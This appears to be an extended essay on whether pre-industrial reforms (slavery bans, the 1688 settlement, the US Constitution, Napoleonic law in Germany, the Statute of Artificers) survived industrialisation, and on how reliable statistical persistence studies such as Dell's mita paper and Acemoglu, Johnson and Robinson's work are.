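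Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union ignored the prohibition in their labour camps, but it still had some force after the war. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal listed enslavement among the crimes against humanity, and the judges sentenced the official in charge of Germany's forced-labour programme to death. One of the judges was Soviet, even though the Soviet Union still held large numbers of people in its own labour camps.

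The effect of abolition survived in a weakened form. A person born in 1950 was extremely unlikely to be anyone's legal property. In most countries, a government or employer was also much less likely to force that person to work than in 1750, but the risk depended on where they lived, and the laws of the 1830s gave no protection against a state determined to use forced labour.

### Bans that held and bans that did not

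Three earlier attempts to restrict slavery had very different fates.

Georgia began as a colony without slaves. The Trustees who ran it from London persuaded Parliament to ban slavery there in 1735. Gerber, in *Georgia's anti-slavery origins*, finds philanthropic, economic and military reasons for the ban. According to a reference article quoted by The Legal Genealogist, the Trustees did not object to slavery on principle, and had argued that the colony could not survive the threat from Spanish Florida if it had slaves. Some settlers did object on principle, and in January 1739 a group of them petitioned the Trustees to keep the ban. But the New Georgia Encyclopedia records that 121 others had signed a petition the year before asking for sweeping changes, and their neighbours in South Carolina were growing rich from slave labour.

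In 1742 Georgia's founder, James Oglethorpe, defeated the Spanish and went back to England. Settlers then smuggled in slaves through Augusta, with help from South Carolina, while the leading Trustees were losing interest or falling ill, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Slavery in Colonial Georgia*. The Trustees gave in, and slavery became legal on 1 January 1751. *Total Slave Population by State, 1790-1860* lists 29,264 slaves in Georgia in 1790 and 462,198 in 1860.

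The Northwest Ordinance of 1787, which set out how the United States would govern the land north of the Ohio River, looked no stronger. Nathan Dane of Massachusetts proposed its sixth article, banning slavery, on the day of the final vote, and Congress accepted it without debate. *Slavery and the Northwest Ordinance* (Finkelman 1986) shows how little the ban did at first. Nobody seems to have gained their freedom from it in its first ten years. The territorial governor decided that it did not apply to slaves already there, and a judge who tried to free some of them had to resign. In what became Illinois, owners held people under "indentures" that lasted for life. Slavery did not end completely in the region until 1848, and by then two or three thousand people had been slaves on officially free soil.

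The article may also have helped slavery elsewhere. It let owners recover slaves who escaped into the territory, the first such protection from the national government, and it suggested that land *south* of the Ohio was open to slavery. Finkelman thinks some southern delegates voted for it for these reasons.

It nevertheless discouraged slaveholders from moving to the region, and over a generation this changed who lived there. Among those it attracted was Edward Coles, a Virginian who had inherited 23 slaves and wanted to free them. He took them to Illinois, freeing them on the way, and in 1822 became the state's governor, partly because two other candidates split the proslavery vote. Proslavery legislators then tried to call a convention to rewrite the state constitution. This required two-thirds of the legislature, which they got by unseating an opponent, and then a majority of the voters.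 Dan Monroe's short biography of Coles describes him sending out antislavery pamphlets at his own expense, writing articles under false names and buying a share in a newspaper. Voters rejected the convention on 2 August 1824 by fewer than 2,000 votes, with 57% against it according to the Madison County Historical Society's *Governor Edward Coles*.

Some historians think economics mattered more than Dane or Coles, because cotton drew slaveholders south, where slaves were most profitable. Finkelman accepts this as part of the explanation, but believes Illinois would probably have become a slave state in the 1820s without the political obstacles. Congress was unlikely to admit Illinois with a proslavery constitution, partly because many northern members had come to revere the Ordinance. The small margin in 1824 supports him, since the pull of cotton had not been enough to decide the outcome.

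France's abolition of slavery in 1794 had different results in different colonies. The law never took effect in Martinique because the British occupied it. In Guadeloupe, French officials freed the slaves, and many of them became soldiers. When Napoleon decided to restore slavery in 1802, his troops crushed their resistance and put the survivors back to work on the plantations. In Saint-Domingue, a much larger army of former slaves defeated his troops.

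These differences depended less on moral conviction than on whether the ban still had capable local defenders once the original reason for it had gone. The French law of 1794 used the most principled language, while Dane's article seems to have passed partly for cynical reasons. In Georgia the military reason disappeared in 1742, and the remaining supporters were few and poor. In France the revolutionary government had needed freed slaves to fight for it against Britain and Spain, but Napoleon thought he no longer needed them. Over nearly forty years under the Ordinance, a population grew up with its own reasons to keep slavery out. Some of these were moral, but many white farmers simply did not want to compete with slave labour or live near Black people.

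The number of people who had to agree to a reversal also mattered. Napoleon could restore slavery almost by himself, and the Trustees needed only a willing Parliament. In Illinois, the proslavery side had to win over the legislature, the voters and probably Congress. But these are only a few cases, and they differed in other ways too, including profit. Slavery in Illinois never offered as much money as sugar brought to Guadeloupe.

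The Ordinance's wording lasted even longer than its effect on Illinois. The clause Dane hurriedly added banned slavery "otherwise than in the punishment of crimes" (House Divided, *1787 Northwest Ordinance*). Congress reused much of this wording in 1865 in the constitutional amendment that abolished slavery throughout the country. The exception for punishment became the amendment's biggest loophole, as Southern states arrested large numbers of freed people for offences such as vagrancy and leased them to mines, railways and plantations.

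### What the abolitionists expected

The London committee of 1787 campaigned against the slave trade first and left slavery itself for later. Ending the trade seemed more achievable, and the campaigners thought it would also do much to end slavery. If planters could no longer buy replacements, they would have to feed their slaves better, work them less and encourage them to raise families. Slaves would gradually become more like free labourers, and slavery would die out.

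This forecast failed in the British colonies, and Kaufmann and Pape list it among several hopes that proved false. Neither stopping the trade nor the period of "apprenticeship" after 1834 improved conditions for slaves. Other countries did not follow Britain's example. Free workers did not grow sugar as cheaply as slaves did, although Adam Smith and many abolitionists had argued that free labour was cheaper in the end. From 1835 to 1846 Britain protected its colonies from slave-grown sugar, which cost consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then began to remove this protection, so British shoppers bought more sugar from Cuba and Brazil.

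The United States is a more damaging case for the theory. It banned imports from 1808, and its enslaved population grew through births, as the reformers had hoped would happen in the Caribbean, but slavery did not wither. The births made American planters independent of Africa, and owners in Virginia could sell people to the cotton states at high prices. Some Americans who disliked slavery, including Thomas Jefferson, supported "diffusion", the idea that spreading enslaved people over more territory would be good for everyone. They had an excuse to let slavery expand because they predicted it would do good.

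These mistakes were understandable. The Nation (2024) points out that slavery seemed to be mostly dying out in the early 1800s, as Britain and the United States had ended the African slave trade and the northern states were freeing the children of slaves. Someone who extended the trend of 1780 to 1808 would have predicted that slavery would end within a couple of generations, and would not have foreseen the effect of cotton.

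The benefits of the 1833 law were easier to predict than those of the 1807 law. The 1833 law freed people directly, and its value hardly depended on the price of sugar or on what Brazil did. The value of the 1807 law, which banned the British slave trade, depended more on how others responded. For its first forty years, its direct benefit was much smaller than supporters had promised, because foreign ships replaced British ones. It probably still did good, since it removed the largest carrier and committed Britain to the long campaign that eventually closed the trade. If so, anyone who defended it in 1807 by predicting that planters would become kinder was right that it would do good but wrong about why.

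Some supporters of abolition did not rely on optimistic forecasts. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, even though they said they expected to lose exports to Africa if it were abolished. They objected to the trade because it was cruel, so later changes in the sugar and cotton industries could not have refuted their case.

### Would it have helped to know where industry would arise?

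Abolition provides some support for Aird's suggestion that early campaigners could have used knowledge of the coming transition to choose where to work. In 1792, Denmark became the first European country to legislate against its own slave trade, but this had little effect on the Atlantic trade because Denmark carried few slaves. Britain acted fifteen years later and had the ships and money to stop other countries as well, so a successful campaign in London achieved far more than one in Copenhagen.

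But people could see this without predicting the steam engine. In 1787 Britain was already the largest slave trader and the leading naval power. The Danish minister behind the law of 1792, himself a large slaveholder, acted partly because he expected Britain and France to abolish their trades soon and then press small countries to do the same. He expected British abolition too early and was wrong about France, but he knew which countries were powerful. Industrialisation made Britain richer and its navy stronger, so foreseeing it would have given campaigners another reason to work in London, where the committee already was.

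Knowing *where* factories would appear would also not have helped much in predicting where slavery would grow. A campaigner who learned in 1784 that industry was coming to Lancashire would not have thought of Alabama, which had 435,080 slaves in 1860. To make that connection, she would also have had to know that the mills would spin cotton, that their existing suppliers would fall short, and that someone would invent a better cotton gin. Aird's list does include "how" industrialisation would happen, which was by far the most useful item for predicting where slavery would grow.

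In 1784 Congress considered banning slavery after 1800 in all the western territories, including the land that became Alabama and Mississippi. The proposal fell one state's vote short. With hindsight it looks like one of the best opportunities opponents of slavery ever had, but it is much less clear that the ban would have held. In Illinois, where slaves were only moderately profitable, a ban came close to defeat after 37 years. Settlers in Alabama would have had far more to gain by breaking it, as they had in Georgia. Even a successful ban would not in itself have freed the people whom owners later took there. They would have remained slaves further east. The ban might have lowered the price of slaves and made emancipation in Virginia cheaper, but that is speculation.

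Knowledge of the transition could have been more reliably useful in the Northwest. Ohio, Indiana, Illinois, Michigan and Wisconsin, the five free states formed from the territory, gave Abraham Lincoln 58 of his 180 electoral votes in 1860, when he needed 152 to win. They then sent several hundred thousand men to the war that ended American slavery. The Ordinance was not responsible for all of that, since Michigan and Wisconsin were never likely to attract many slaveholders. But if Ohio, Indiana and Illinois alone had become slave states and voted against him, he would have had 133 votes, short of a majority. Someone who had foreseen in 1787 that these empty-looking lands would fill with farms, railways and factories would have had good reason to work harder on Dane's article, and perhaps to add the enforcement clause it lacked.

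Such knowledge would have been most useful in the 1780s and 1790s, before planters had settled the cotton lands and grown rich enough to defend slavery there. By about 1820 cotton's effect on slavery was obvious, but the planters of the new states already had seats in Congress.

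## Did political and legal reforms made before industrialisation shape what followed?

Much of the political and legal reform made shortly before industrialisation lasted through it. In England, Parliament limited the power of the Crown in 1688. In the United States, the Philadelphia convention of 1787 agreed a rule that gave the cotton states more seats in Congress than their free populations justified. Soon afterwards, French armies replaced the old laws of western Germany. An older English law, the Statute of Artificers of 1563, mostly did not survive industrialisation.

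### The English settlement of 1688

In 1688 the Dutch prince William of Orange landed in England with an army, James II fled, and Parliament offered the throne to William and his wife Mary on conditions. Many supporters of this "Glorious Revolution" wanted a Protestant king. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that the winners also wanted to stop kings from taking people's money. In 1617, for example, James I borrowed nearly £100,000 for a year, but the lenders did not get it back until 1628. In 1640 Charles I's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London.

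After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation and audited spending, and kings could no longer dismiss judges for unwelcome rulings. Kings had evaded such limits before, but North and Weingast think these held because each side had reasons to keep them. Parliament paid for William's war against France, so he had less need to seize anything, and he knew the country had already removed two kings. Parliament could not easily abuse its position, because handing out private favours now required the agreement of the Crown, Parliament and the courts. Mokyr and Nye (2018) trace a related idea to the economist Mancur Olson, who thought the stronger national government weakened groups that lived off special favours.

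#### Did it make property and credit safer?

The government owed about £1 million in 1688 and nearly £17 million in 1697. It paid 14% on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s and 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast infer from this that lenders had come to trust a government that needed Parliament's consent to break its promises.

Gregory Clark drew the opposite conclusion from a longer record. If owners had feared confiscation before 1688, they would have demanded higher returns to make up for the risk, and returns should have dropped once the danger passed. He tracked what charities earned on land, houses and private loans from 1540 to 1837, found no such drop, and inferred that property was already secure by 1600. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that interest rates on government debt stayed high and volatile for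 four decades after the revolution, and that Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well.

The political scientist Gary Cox answers both in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012). He points out that charities were probably low on any king's list of victims, so their returns are weak evidence about riskier property. He also argues that lenders who distrust a king mostly refuse to lend to him, since a higher interest rate only gives him more reason to default. The amount of lending is therefore a better test than the interest rate. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693 and £29.6 million of it by 1715.

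*The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market* (2019) supports Cox with a more direct comparison. Charles II stopped paying some of his creditors in 1672, but people went on trading the debts he owed them. When Parliament authorised payments to resume, yields fell below their level in the years when Charles paid interest, so buyers apparently thought Parliament was a safer debtor than Charles.

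I think Cox has the stronger argument about public credit, but Clark's evidence still counts against the larger claim that ordinary property became safer. Investors did respond where they needed the state's permission. According to figures Cox takes from the economic historian Dan Bogart, builders completed about as much road and river improvement between 1695 and 1709 as in the 85 years before the revolution.

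#### Rules and power

Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a turning point but deny that new rules explain it. A statute from the reign of Edward III had already called for a parliament every year, but kings ignored it for three centuries. From 1689 Parliament did meet every year. The one clearly new rule they find barred Catholics from the throne, and it had little long-term effect on politics or the economy. Cox replies that Parliament did something new by granting taxes for short periods. On his calculation, it could threaten to cut off about 7% of James II's income but 69% of William and Mary's. On either account, a law can have no effect for centuries until somebody has the power to enforce it.

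Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, gives a different explanation of how the revolution may have led to industrialisation. He thinks wealthy people's property had been fairly secure since the thirteenth century, but families tied up their estates so that the living owner could seldom sell or mortgage land, which hindered commerce. The wars that followed 1688 forced the state to build a modern financial system, which encouraged Parliament to loosen the rules so that landowners could borrow against their land. The fastest changes began in the 1750s. Hodgson calls this explanation a hypothesis that needs more evidence. Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* similarly argues that fragmented ownership discouraged investment.

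All these accounts have to explain why about eighty years passed between the revolution and Richard Arkwright's first cotton mills. Pincus and Robinson quote the economic historian Robert Allen's remark that it was a long stretch from the excise tax on beer to Watt's steam engine.

Much of this dispute is irrelevant to Aird's question. If the settlement helped to bring about industrialisation, that is an effect *through* the transition. The carry-over effect is the difference that parliamentary government made to Britain once it had factories, whether or not it helped to create them. Some of that difference was visible in 1833, when William IV, who had defended the slave trade in the House of Lords as a young duke, gave his assent to the Abolition Act. No monarch had refused a bill since 1708, and a king who tried to would have risked losing his ministers and his money.

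#### Would it have happened anyway, and could anyone have known?

North and Weingast admit that England might have reached responsible government in another way, since the common law and Parliament were much older than the Stuarts. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, also traces parliamentary restraint on the Crown to the Middle Ages, and notes that sustained growth began in the seventeenth century. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) argues that the Revolution of 1688 resulted from structural change, above all the rise of landowners who did not depend on royal favour. On that view, the people who drafted the settlement deserve little credit. But North and Weingast think the Crown nearly won, and would very likely have done so with a standing army. In that case, the settlement gave England at least several decades of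 limited government that it would otherwise not have had, and perhaps much more.

The historian J. R. Jones concluded of the settlement that "none of its architects could have predicted its effectiveness". North and Weingast add that its makers did not anticipate how far Parliament would come to dominate the Crown in the later eighteenth century. But like the opponents of slavery, they could judge their reform without such forecasts, because a ruler who can tax people, imprison them and dismiss judges as he likes is dangerous in any economy.

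Whether the reforms did good overall is less clear than this suggests. Parliament was made up of property owners, and it protected property in people along with other property. In 1698 it opened the African trade, until then a royal company's monopoly, to any English merchant who paid a duty, and British slave trading grew enormously. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, after spending much of the previous century enlarging it.

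### The American constitutions

The Americans who broke with Britain in 1776 wrote their new constitutions with the quarrels of the previous century in mind. They are the obvious example of Aird's campaigners for democracy, but their most democratic experiments were the shortest-lived. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 gave the vote to nearly all taxpaying men and put power in a single elected chamber. Its opponents replaced it in 1790. New Jersey's constitution let women with enough property vote until the legislature took the right away in 1807. The more conservative Massachusetts constitution of 1780 is still in force. It declared all men "born free and equal", and within three years judges there were treating slavery as incompatible with it.

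The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 wanted a stronger national government, and many of them thought the states had become too democratic. Some also expected industry to grow. Gouverneur Morris told the convention that the country would before long be full of workers who depended on their employers for a living. James Madison expected that most people would one day own no property. Their forecast of industrial society was better than anything in Huygens or Smith, but Morris used it to argue that only landowners should vote, since employers would control the votes of everyone else. The convention rejected his proposal and let the states decide who could vote. By the late 1850s the states had stopped requiring white men to own property to vote, but several had also taken the vote from free Black men.

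The Constitution's economic rules became more useful as industry grew. They stopped the states from taxing one another's goods and gave Congress power over trade between states. The delegates expected a large market without internal barriers to be valuable, for reasons that had little to do with steam, and they were right. Some of them watched John Fitch try out a steamboat on the Delaware River on 22 August 1787, but nobody there can have had railways in mind. In 1824 the Supreme Court used the trade clause to break up a steamboat monopoly in New York, and Congress later used it to regulate railways.

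#### Harmful clauses that lasted

The US Constitution counted three-fifths of a state's slaves when allocating seats in the House of Representatives. About 698,000 people were enslaved in 1790, so the clause added about 419,000 to the count. At one seat for every 33,000 people, that gave slaveholding areas roughly a dozen extra seats. The clause also gave them more electoral votes. Thomas Jefferson beat John Adams by 73 electoral votes to 65 in 1800, and by most counts he would have lost without it. Another clause prevented Congress from banning slave imports before 1808, and the Constitution barred any amendment to that clause until then.

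Southern delegates accepted the bargain partly because they expected their region to grow faster than the North and soon control the House. Factories and immigration made the North grow faster instead, but the three-fifths clause continued to give the South extra House seats until the Civil War.

Madison's prediction about the Senate, where every state has two seats whatever its population, was more accurate. He warned in July 1787 that this unfairness would get worse with each new state. Virginia then had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, and by 2020 California had nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming. The rule has lasted because the Constitution doesn't let a state lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

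So the obstacles to amendment that MacAskill credits with preserving liberal values preserved these clauses just as well. When a constitution is hard to amend, whatever a convention agrees on is more likely to survive, including the concessions its worst members demand in return for signing.

### French law in German lands

Unlike the Americans, who chose their own constitutions, the people of the Rhineland had French law imposed on them. French armies held the land west of the Rhine for nineteen years, until 1814, and Napoleon set up satellite states further east. The French ended the legal privileges of nobles, abolished feudal dues and serfdom, opened trades that the guilds had controlled, and introduced a civil code that treated men as equals before the law. They also wanted taxes and soldiers from these territories. In 1807 Napoleon told his brother Jérôme, the new king of Westphalia,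 that a people who had experienced good government would not want to go back to Prussian rule, so the reforms would defend his border better than fortresses.

Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, tried to measure what this did in the long run. They compared nineteen German territories, some of which the French had ruled and some not, using the share of people who lived in towns of at least 5,000 as a rough guide to prosperity. Since the lands east of the Elbe had a harsher form of serfdom, they also made the comparison with only the thirteen territories to the west. In outline, their model is

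share in towns = territory effect + year effect + αₜ × years of French rule

The territory effect accounts for some places having always been more urban, and the year effect accounts for growth that all of Germany shared. The coefficient αₜ is then the extra urban growth by year *t* that went with each additional year of French rule.

They found no benefit by 1850. By 1900, each year of French rule was associated with a share of people living in towns that was roughly half a percentage point higher, or about nine points for the Rhineland's nineteen years. They also used the length of French rule to predict how long each territory had lived under the reforms, then tested whether that predicted length explained urban growth. This avoids crediting reforms that a territory adopted because it was already growing. The method works only if French rule affected later urban growth solely through the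 reforms.

Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French Revolution and German Industrialization*, reject the study's conclusion. They dispute how it dates and counts the reforms, and they think coal better explains where German industry grew. The French had occupied the Ruhr and the Saar, which happened to be rich in coal. Saxony also fits the study's conclusion poorly, because it was one of the first German states to industrialise although the French had not governed it and its guilds kept their legal privileges until the 1860s.

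The comparison group is another problem. Prussia abolished serfdom by law in 1807 and opened its trades in 1810, largely because Napoleon had crushed its army in 1806. If the French pushed even their enemies into reform, comparing occupied with unoccupied territories understates French influence. But Prussia's example also suggests that German governments could carry out such reforms themselves, and might eventually have done so without an invasion. I doubt that statistics can settle this with only nineteen territories. The study makes it plausible that the reforms helped, but its estimate of nine points is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

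The period after Napoleon's defeat is in some ways more informative. The returning ruler of Hesse-Kassel threw out the French laws and restored the old order, and Hanover brought back its guilds. Prussia took over the Rhineland and meant to replace the French code there too, but local lawyers and merchants had grown used to it and fought to keep it. It stayed in force until 1900, when a code for the whole of Germany replaced it. As with the bans on slavery, the reforms survived only where they had acquired capable defenders.

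Those defenders could point to benefits they already had, such as public trials and the freedom to enter a trade. But if the study is right, the reforms increased urban growth only after 1850, when the officials who introduced them were long gone. Anyone who had read Adam Smith could have predicted that open trades would make people richer, but not that the main benefit would take half a century to arrive. The growth was also mostly an effect through the transition, because it came from faster industrialisation. Equality before the law is a better candidate for a carry-over effect, since it mattered to a Rhineland miner in 1890 regardless of why the mines had opened. The wars that spread the code killed millions, so these benefits do not show that the conquest was worthwhile for the people who lived through it.

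### The Statute of Artificers

Smith strongly opposed the English equivalent of the guild rules, the Statute of Artificers. Parliament passed it in 1563, a few years after an epidemic had made workers scarce and expensive. Parliament promised in the preamble to banish idleness, help farming and give hired workers suitable wages in good times and bad. The statute required magistrates to set wages each year and barred anyone from practising a skilled trade without a seven-year apprenticeship. It also let the authorities order unemployed people to work on farms.

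The statute lasted for 250 years, but its effect weakened for much of that time. By the mid-eighteenth century, magistrates in many places had stopped setting wages. Judges decided that the apprenticeship rule covered only trades that had existed in 1563. Smith pointed out that this exempted many of the manufactures of Manchester and Birmingham. The industries that would soon transform the country therefore grew up largely outside the statute's control.

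Workers then tried to have the old labour laws enforced again. Handloom weavers whose pay was falling asked magistrates to fix their wages, as the laws allowed, and craftsmen took employers to court for hiring men who had not served an apprenticeship. Parliament responded by repealing the wage clauses in 1813 and the apprenticeship clauses in 1814. Most of the people who signed petitions to keep the apprenticeship rules could not vote. The historian E. P. Thompson reports that there were about 300,000 of them, compared with about 2,000 who signed for repeal.

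Repeal was not obviously a mistake, because the apprenticeship rules kept poor people out of good trades as well as protecting those already inside, and wage-setting had usually meant a *maximum* wage. But in 1812 the weavers needed the promise of a suitable wage in bad times, and repeal removed it just as industrialisation made it most valuable to them.

Another part of the statute, which let magistrates imprison workers who left before their contracts ended, had a much more lasting effect. Parliament extended the principle in later acts, and employers in mines, potteries and ironworks found it very useful. In the 1860s English and Welsh courts heard about 10,000 cases a year against workers for breach of contract. Parliament ended the practice only in 1875, eight years after it had given many urban workers the vote.

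### Useful to whom?

The apprenticeship rule and the American trade clause were both economic regulations, but the trade clause was easier to apply to new circumstances. The apprenticeship rule specified how people must learn a particular list of trades, and it became an obstacle or an irrelevance when that list went out of date. The trade clause settled only who could make rules about commerce, so Congress could apply it to steamboats and then to railways. The English settlement was similarly adaptable, since Parliament could authorise turnpikes and canals in the eighteenth century and limit factory working hours in the nineteenth without changing it.

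A rule also needed support from people who had power in the industrial world, and with that support it could survive even if it hindered industry. Government bondholders wanted Parliament to control the public debt, and Rhineland merchants wanted the French code. The weavers wanted their wage clauses just as much but had no votes. The English landowners who had tied up their estates were influential, so their arrangements lasted well into the nineteenth century even though they made land harder to sell or borrow against.

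This complicates the model of survival, which treats the chance that an effect survives (σ) and the chance that a surviving effect is good (q) as separate numbers. If the winners of a transition decide what to keep, the two are connected. Suppose a law contains ten protections for workers and ten powers for employers, all equally important, and two of the protections and eight of the powers survive the transition. The good share of the law falls from half to a fifth. A reformer who judges the law as a whole will expect its later effects to be much better than they are.

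Reforms that widen the vote are a partial exception, because they help decide who the winners are. The vote gave British workers a way to get rid of the prison clauses in 1875. Even someone who had never seen a factory could have foreseen this kind of benefit. So could Morris, who expected there to be factory workers and wanted to keep them from voting.

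## How strong is the statistical evidence that old institutions have lasting effects?

The comparison of German territories under French rule is a persistence study, which is a statistical study linking an event or institution of the distant past to outcomes long afterwards. Economists have published many of these since 2000, linking, for instance, medieval pogroms to votes for the Nazis and the slave trade to poverty in Africa today. If such results are right, the effects of old institutions can outlast enormous economic changes, as Aird supposed.

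### The mita boundary

*The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010), one of the best-known persistence studies, examines whether places in Peru that had been subject to forced labour were still poorer two centuries later. From 1573 the Spanish government made more than 200 indigenous communities send a seventh of their men to work in the silver mines at Potosí and the mercury mines at Huancavelica. This system, the *mita*, lasted until 1812, when the silver had run out.

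Comparing them with the rest of Peru would not answer this, because officials had chosen districts that were near the mines and high up. They believed that only highlanders could survive heavy work at over 4,000 metres. Dell instead compared districts just inside the boundary of the mita with districts just outside it. Every community inside sent the same share of its men and every community outside sent none, so the burden changed abruptly at a line, while most other things changed gradually. Statisticians call this design a regression discontinuity. In outline, the model is

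log consumption = constant + γ × inside + smooth effect of location + terrain and family size + error

where "inside" is 1 for a household within the boundary and 0 for one outside it, so γ measures the jump at the line.

The method fails if something else also changes abruptly at the boundary. Dell therefore left out the long stretches that follow the edge of the Andes and used a part in southern Peru where the land is much the same on both sides. Within 100 kilometres of the boundary, the average elevation is 4,042 metres inside the mita area and 4,018 metres outside. Spanish tax assessments from just before the mita began were also about equal on the two sides.

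Dell estimated that households inside the boundary consumed about 25% less in 2001 than they would have without the mita. Young schoolchildren there were about six percentage points more likely to have stunted growth, which affected 40% of young schoolchildren in the region.

The consumption result is less certain than it appears from the headline figure, because it depends on how one models the smooth effect of location. Dell tried three models. Two used a single distance, to Potosí or to the boundary, and gave clear results. The third used longitude and latitude together, which allows for more complicated patterns. It also gave a fall of about 25%, but with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 49% lower to 11% higher. The household survey covered only 71 districts, too few for such a flexible model. The height data covered nearly 159,000 children in 289 districts, and 11 of Dell's 12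 estimates for stunting were statistically significant, though some only at the lenient 10% level.

#### How the effect lasted

Spain had abolished the mita, so something else must have made its effect last. Dell's explanation starts with haciendas, large estates with a workforce attached. Colonial officials kept them out of mita districts because hacienda owners would have competed with the mines for workers. By 1689 the average mita district had only one hacienda, and Dell estimates that it would have had about 11 more without the mita.

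Landowners outside the mita boundary used their secure titles and political connections to get roads built. Peru broke up the haciendas in the 1970s, but the roads remained, and small farmers now use them to reach markets. Inside the boundary, the new Peruvian republic abolished communal landholding without giving peasants enforceable titles. Aspiring landowners then seized much of the land, and rebellions and banditry followed. Mita districts today have about 20 metres of regional road per square kilometre, and Dell's model predicts they would have had about 30 metres more without the mita.

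The bans on slavery and the French legal code survived where they had capable defenders. The mita's effect lasted even though nobody defended it after 1812, because it had changed who owned the land and where the roads went. So an institution can disappear in a transition and still have effects afterwards.

Two features of the case limit what it can show about Aird's question. The first is migration. In 1689, 52.5% of people in the exempt districts Dell had data for had ancestors whom the state had assigned to live elsewhere, compared with 35% in mita districts. If the people who fled the mita were unusually capable, their move would have made the districts inside the boundary poorer and those outside it richer, and the loss to Peru as a whole would be smaller than the gap between the two sides. The second is that industrialisation had barely reached this region, where about 70% of people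 still worked mainly in farming. The study is therefore better evidence that effects can last for two centuries than that they can last through an industrial revolution.

### When the chance to industrialise arrived

*Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002), which addressed industrialisation directly, compared countries that Europeans had colonised. In 1500 some of the world's richest societies were in the lands of the Mughal, Aztec and Inca empires. North America, Australia and New Zealand were less developed then, but are now richer than the countries that occupy the territories of those empires.

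Nobody measured national income in 1500, so the three economists used the share of people living in towns, as in the German study, and the number of people per square kilometre. Only productive farmland could feed large towns or dense populations. They had no detailed figures for towns in sub-Saharan Africa, so the countries there appear only in the comparison by density. Splitting the former colonies into halves shows the reversal on either measure:

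| Measure in 1500 | Average in the lower half | Average in the upper half | Income of the lower half in 1995, relative to the upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| People living in towns | 2.4% (21 countries) | 10.5% (20 countries) | about 2.0 times |
| People per square kilometre | 0.8 (47 countries) | 9.1 (44 countries) | about 2.2 times |

Acemoglu and colleagues explain this by what the colonisers did. Europeans settled in large numbers where few people lived, and set up institutions that protected the property of a broad part of society. Where the population was large and prosperous, they could make more money by forcing people to work in mines, as they did under the mita, or by taking over existing systems of tax and tribute.

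The timing is the most important part of their argument. If secure property had always made a large difference, the settler colonies should have pulled ahead soon after the settlers arrived. Instead the reversal happened in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, as industry spread. A small elite can run a profitable silver mine or sugar plantation with forced labour. Industry needs investment from many people, and they will hold back if the elite can take whatever they build. We can write the claim as

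log income = a + (b + c × opportunity to industrialise) × quality of institutions

with *b* small and *c* large. Suppose that *b* is 0.05, *c* is 0.35, and the opportunity rises from 0 to 1. A difference of two points in the quality of institutions then makes one country 11% richer than another before industry arrives, and 2.2 times as rich afterwards. These numbers are invented, but they show how a transition could turn a minor difference into a major one.

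The survival model counts only the years an effect lasts, so it would understate the value of a reform whose effects grew during the transition. Most of the growth here would still have come through the transition, because the institutions mattered by determining which countries industrialised. Harms grew in the same way as benefits. The reversal also concerns places rather than the families who lived there in 1500. Much of the native population of North America and New Zealand did not survive colonisation, so the settlers' secure property rights did not benefit them.

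#### Other explanations

Geography might explain the reversal instead. Heavy ploughs and crop rotation suited temperate countries, which could have overtaken the tropics as these techniques spread. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that European farming reached North America well before the reversal. They also looked for signs that coal or access to the sea had caused industrialisation, and found none.

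*The 'Reversal of Fortune'* (2021), a post on the website Capital as Power, describes an explanation based on trade. Nineteenth-century globalisation improved the terms on which countries could sell their produce, and Australia had plenty of new land to farm while Egypt did not. Densely populated countries therefore fell behind sparsely populated ones, whatever their institutions. On this account, a transition also enlarged an old difference, but that difference was in land per person, which reformers had not created.

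#### The settlers' death rates

Even if good institutions and wealth go together, wealth may be the cause, since rich countries can afford better courts. The same three economists had tried to rule this out in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by using the death rates of early European settlers. Where disease killed many settlers, few others came, and the colonisers were more likely to set up extractive institutions. If those deaths affect modern incomes only through institutions, then

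effect of institutions = income gap linked to mortality ÷ institutional gap linked to mortality

Albouy (2012), a comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, challenged the paper's death rates. The paper had assigned 36 of its 64 countries rates from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. It had also mixed rates for labourers, bishops and soldiers, many of them on campaign, in a way that favoured its hypothesis. After Albouy dealt with these problems, the link between mortality and institutions was no longer robust. The estimated effect of institutions is a fraction with that link on the bottom. Because the link could be close to zero, the effect could be almost any size, and Albouy's confidence intervals were often infinite.

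In their working paper *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011) agreed that a few very high death rates were a concern, but found that limiting their influence strengthened the results. In the published version of the reply (2012), they added that Albouy had dropped all the data from Latin America and much of the data from Africa, almost 60% of the sample, despite plenty of evidence for those places. They also said that he was inconsistent about which soldiers counted as being on campaign, and that even modest corrections undermined his claims.

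The reply makes Albouy's conclusion much less secure. But the argument still depends on which bishops and soldiers one counts, and that is a weak basis for a general claim about why some countries are rich.

### Patterns in random noise

Another criticism applies to nearly all persistence studies, including the mita study. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so a hundred neighbouring districts provide much less information than a hundred unrelated ones. Many variables also change steadily across a map. Northern Italy, for example, differs from southern Italy in almost every respect. Two such variables can be closely correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other.

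*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly 2019) replaced the historical variable in 27 well-known studies with artificial noise that had a similar geographical pattern. In most cases the noise explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did. *Understanding Persistence* (Kelly 2020) added simple checks for geographical trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

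Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each two unrelated values, both drawn from smooth random patterns. A standard test should wrongly find a link between the values about 5% of the time, but it found one 38% of the time.

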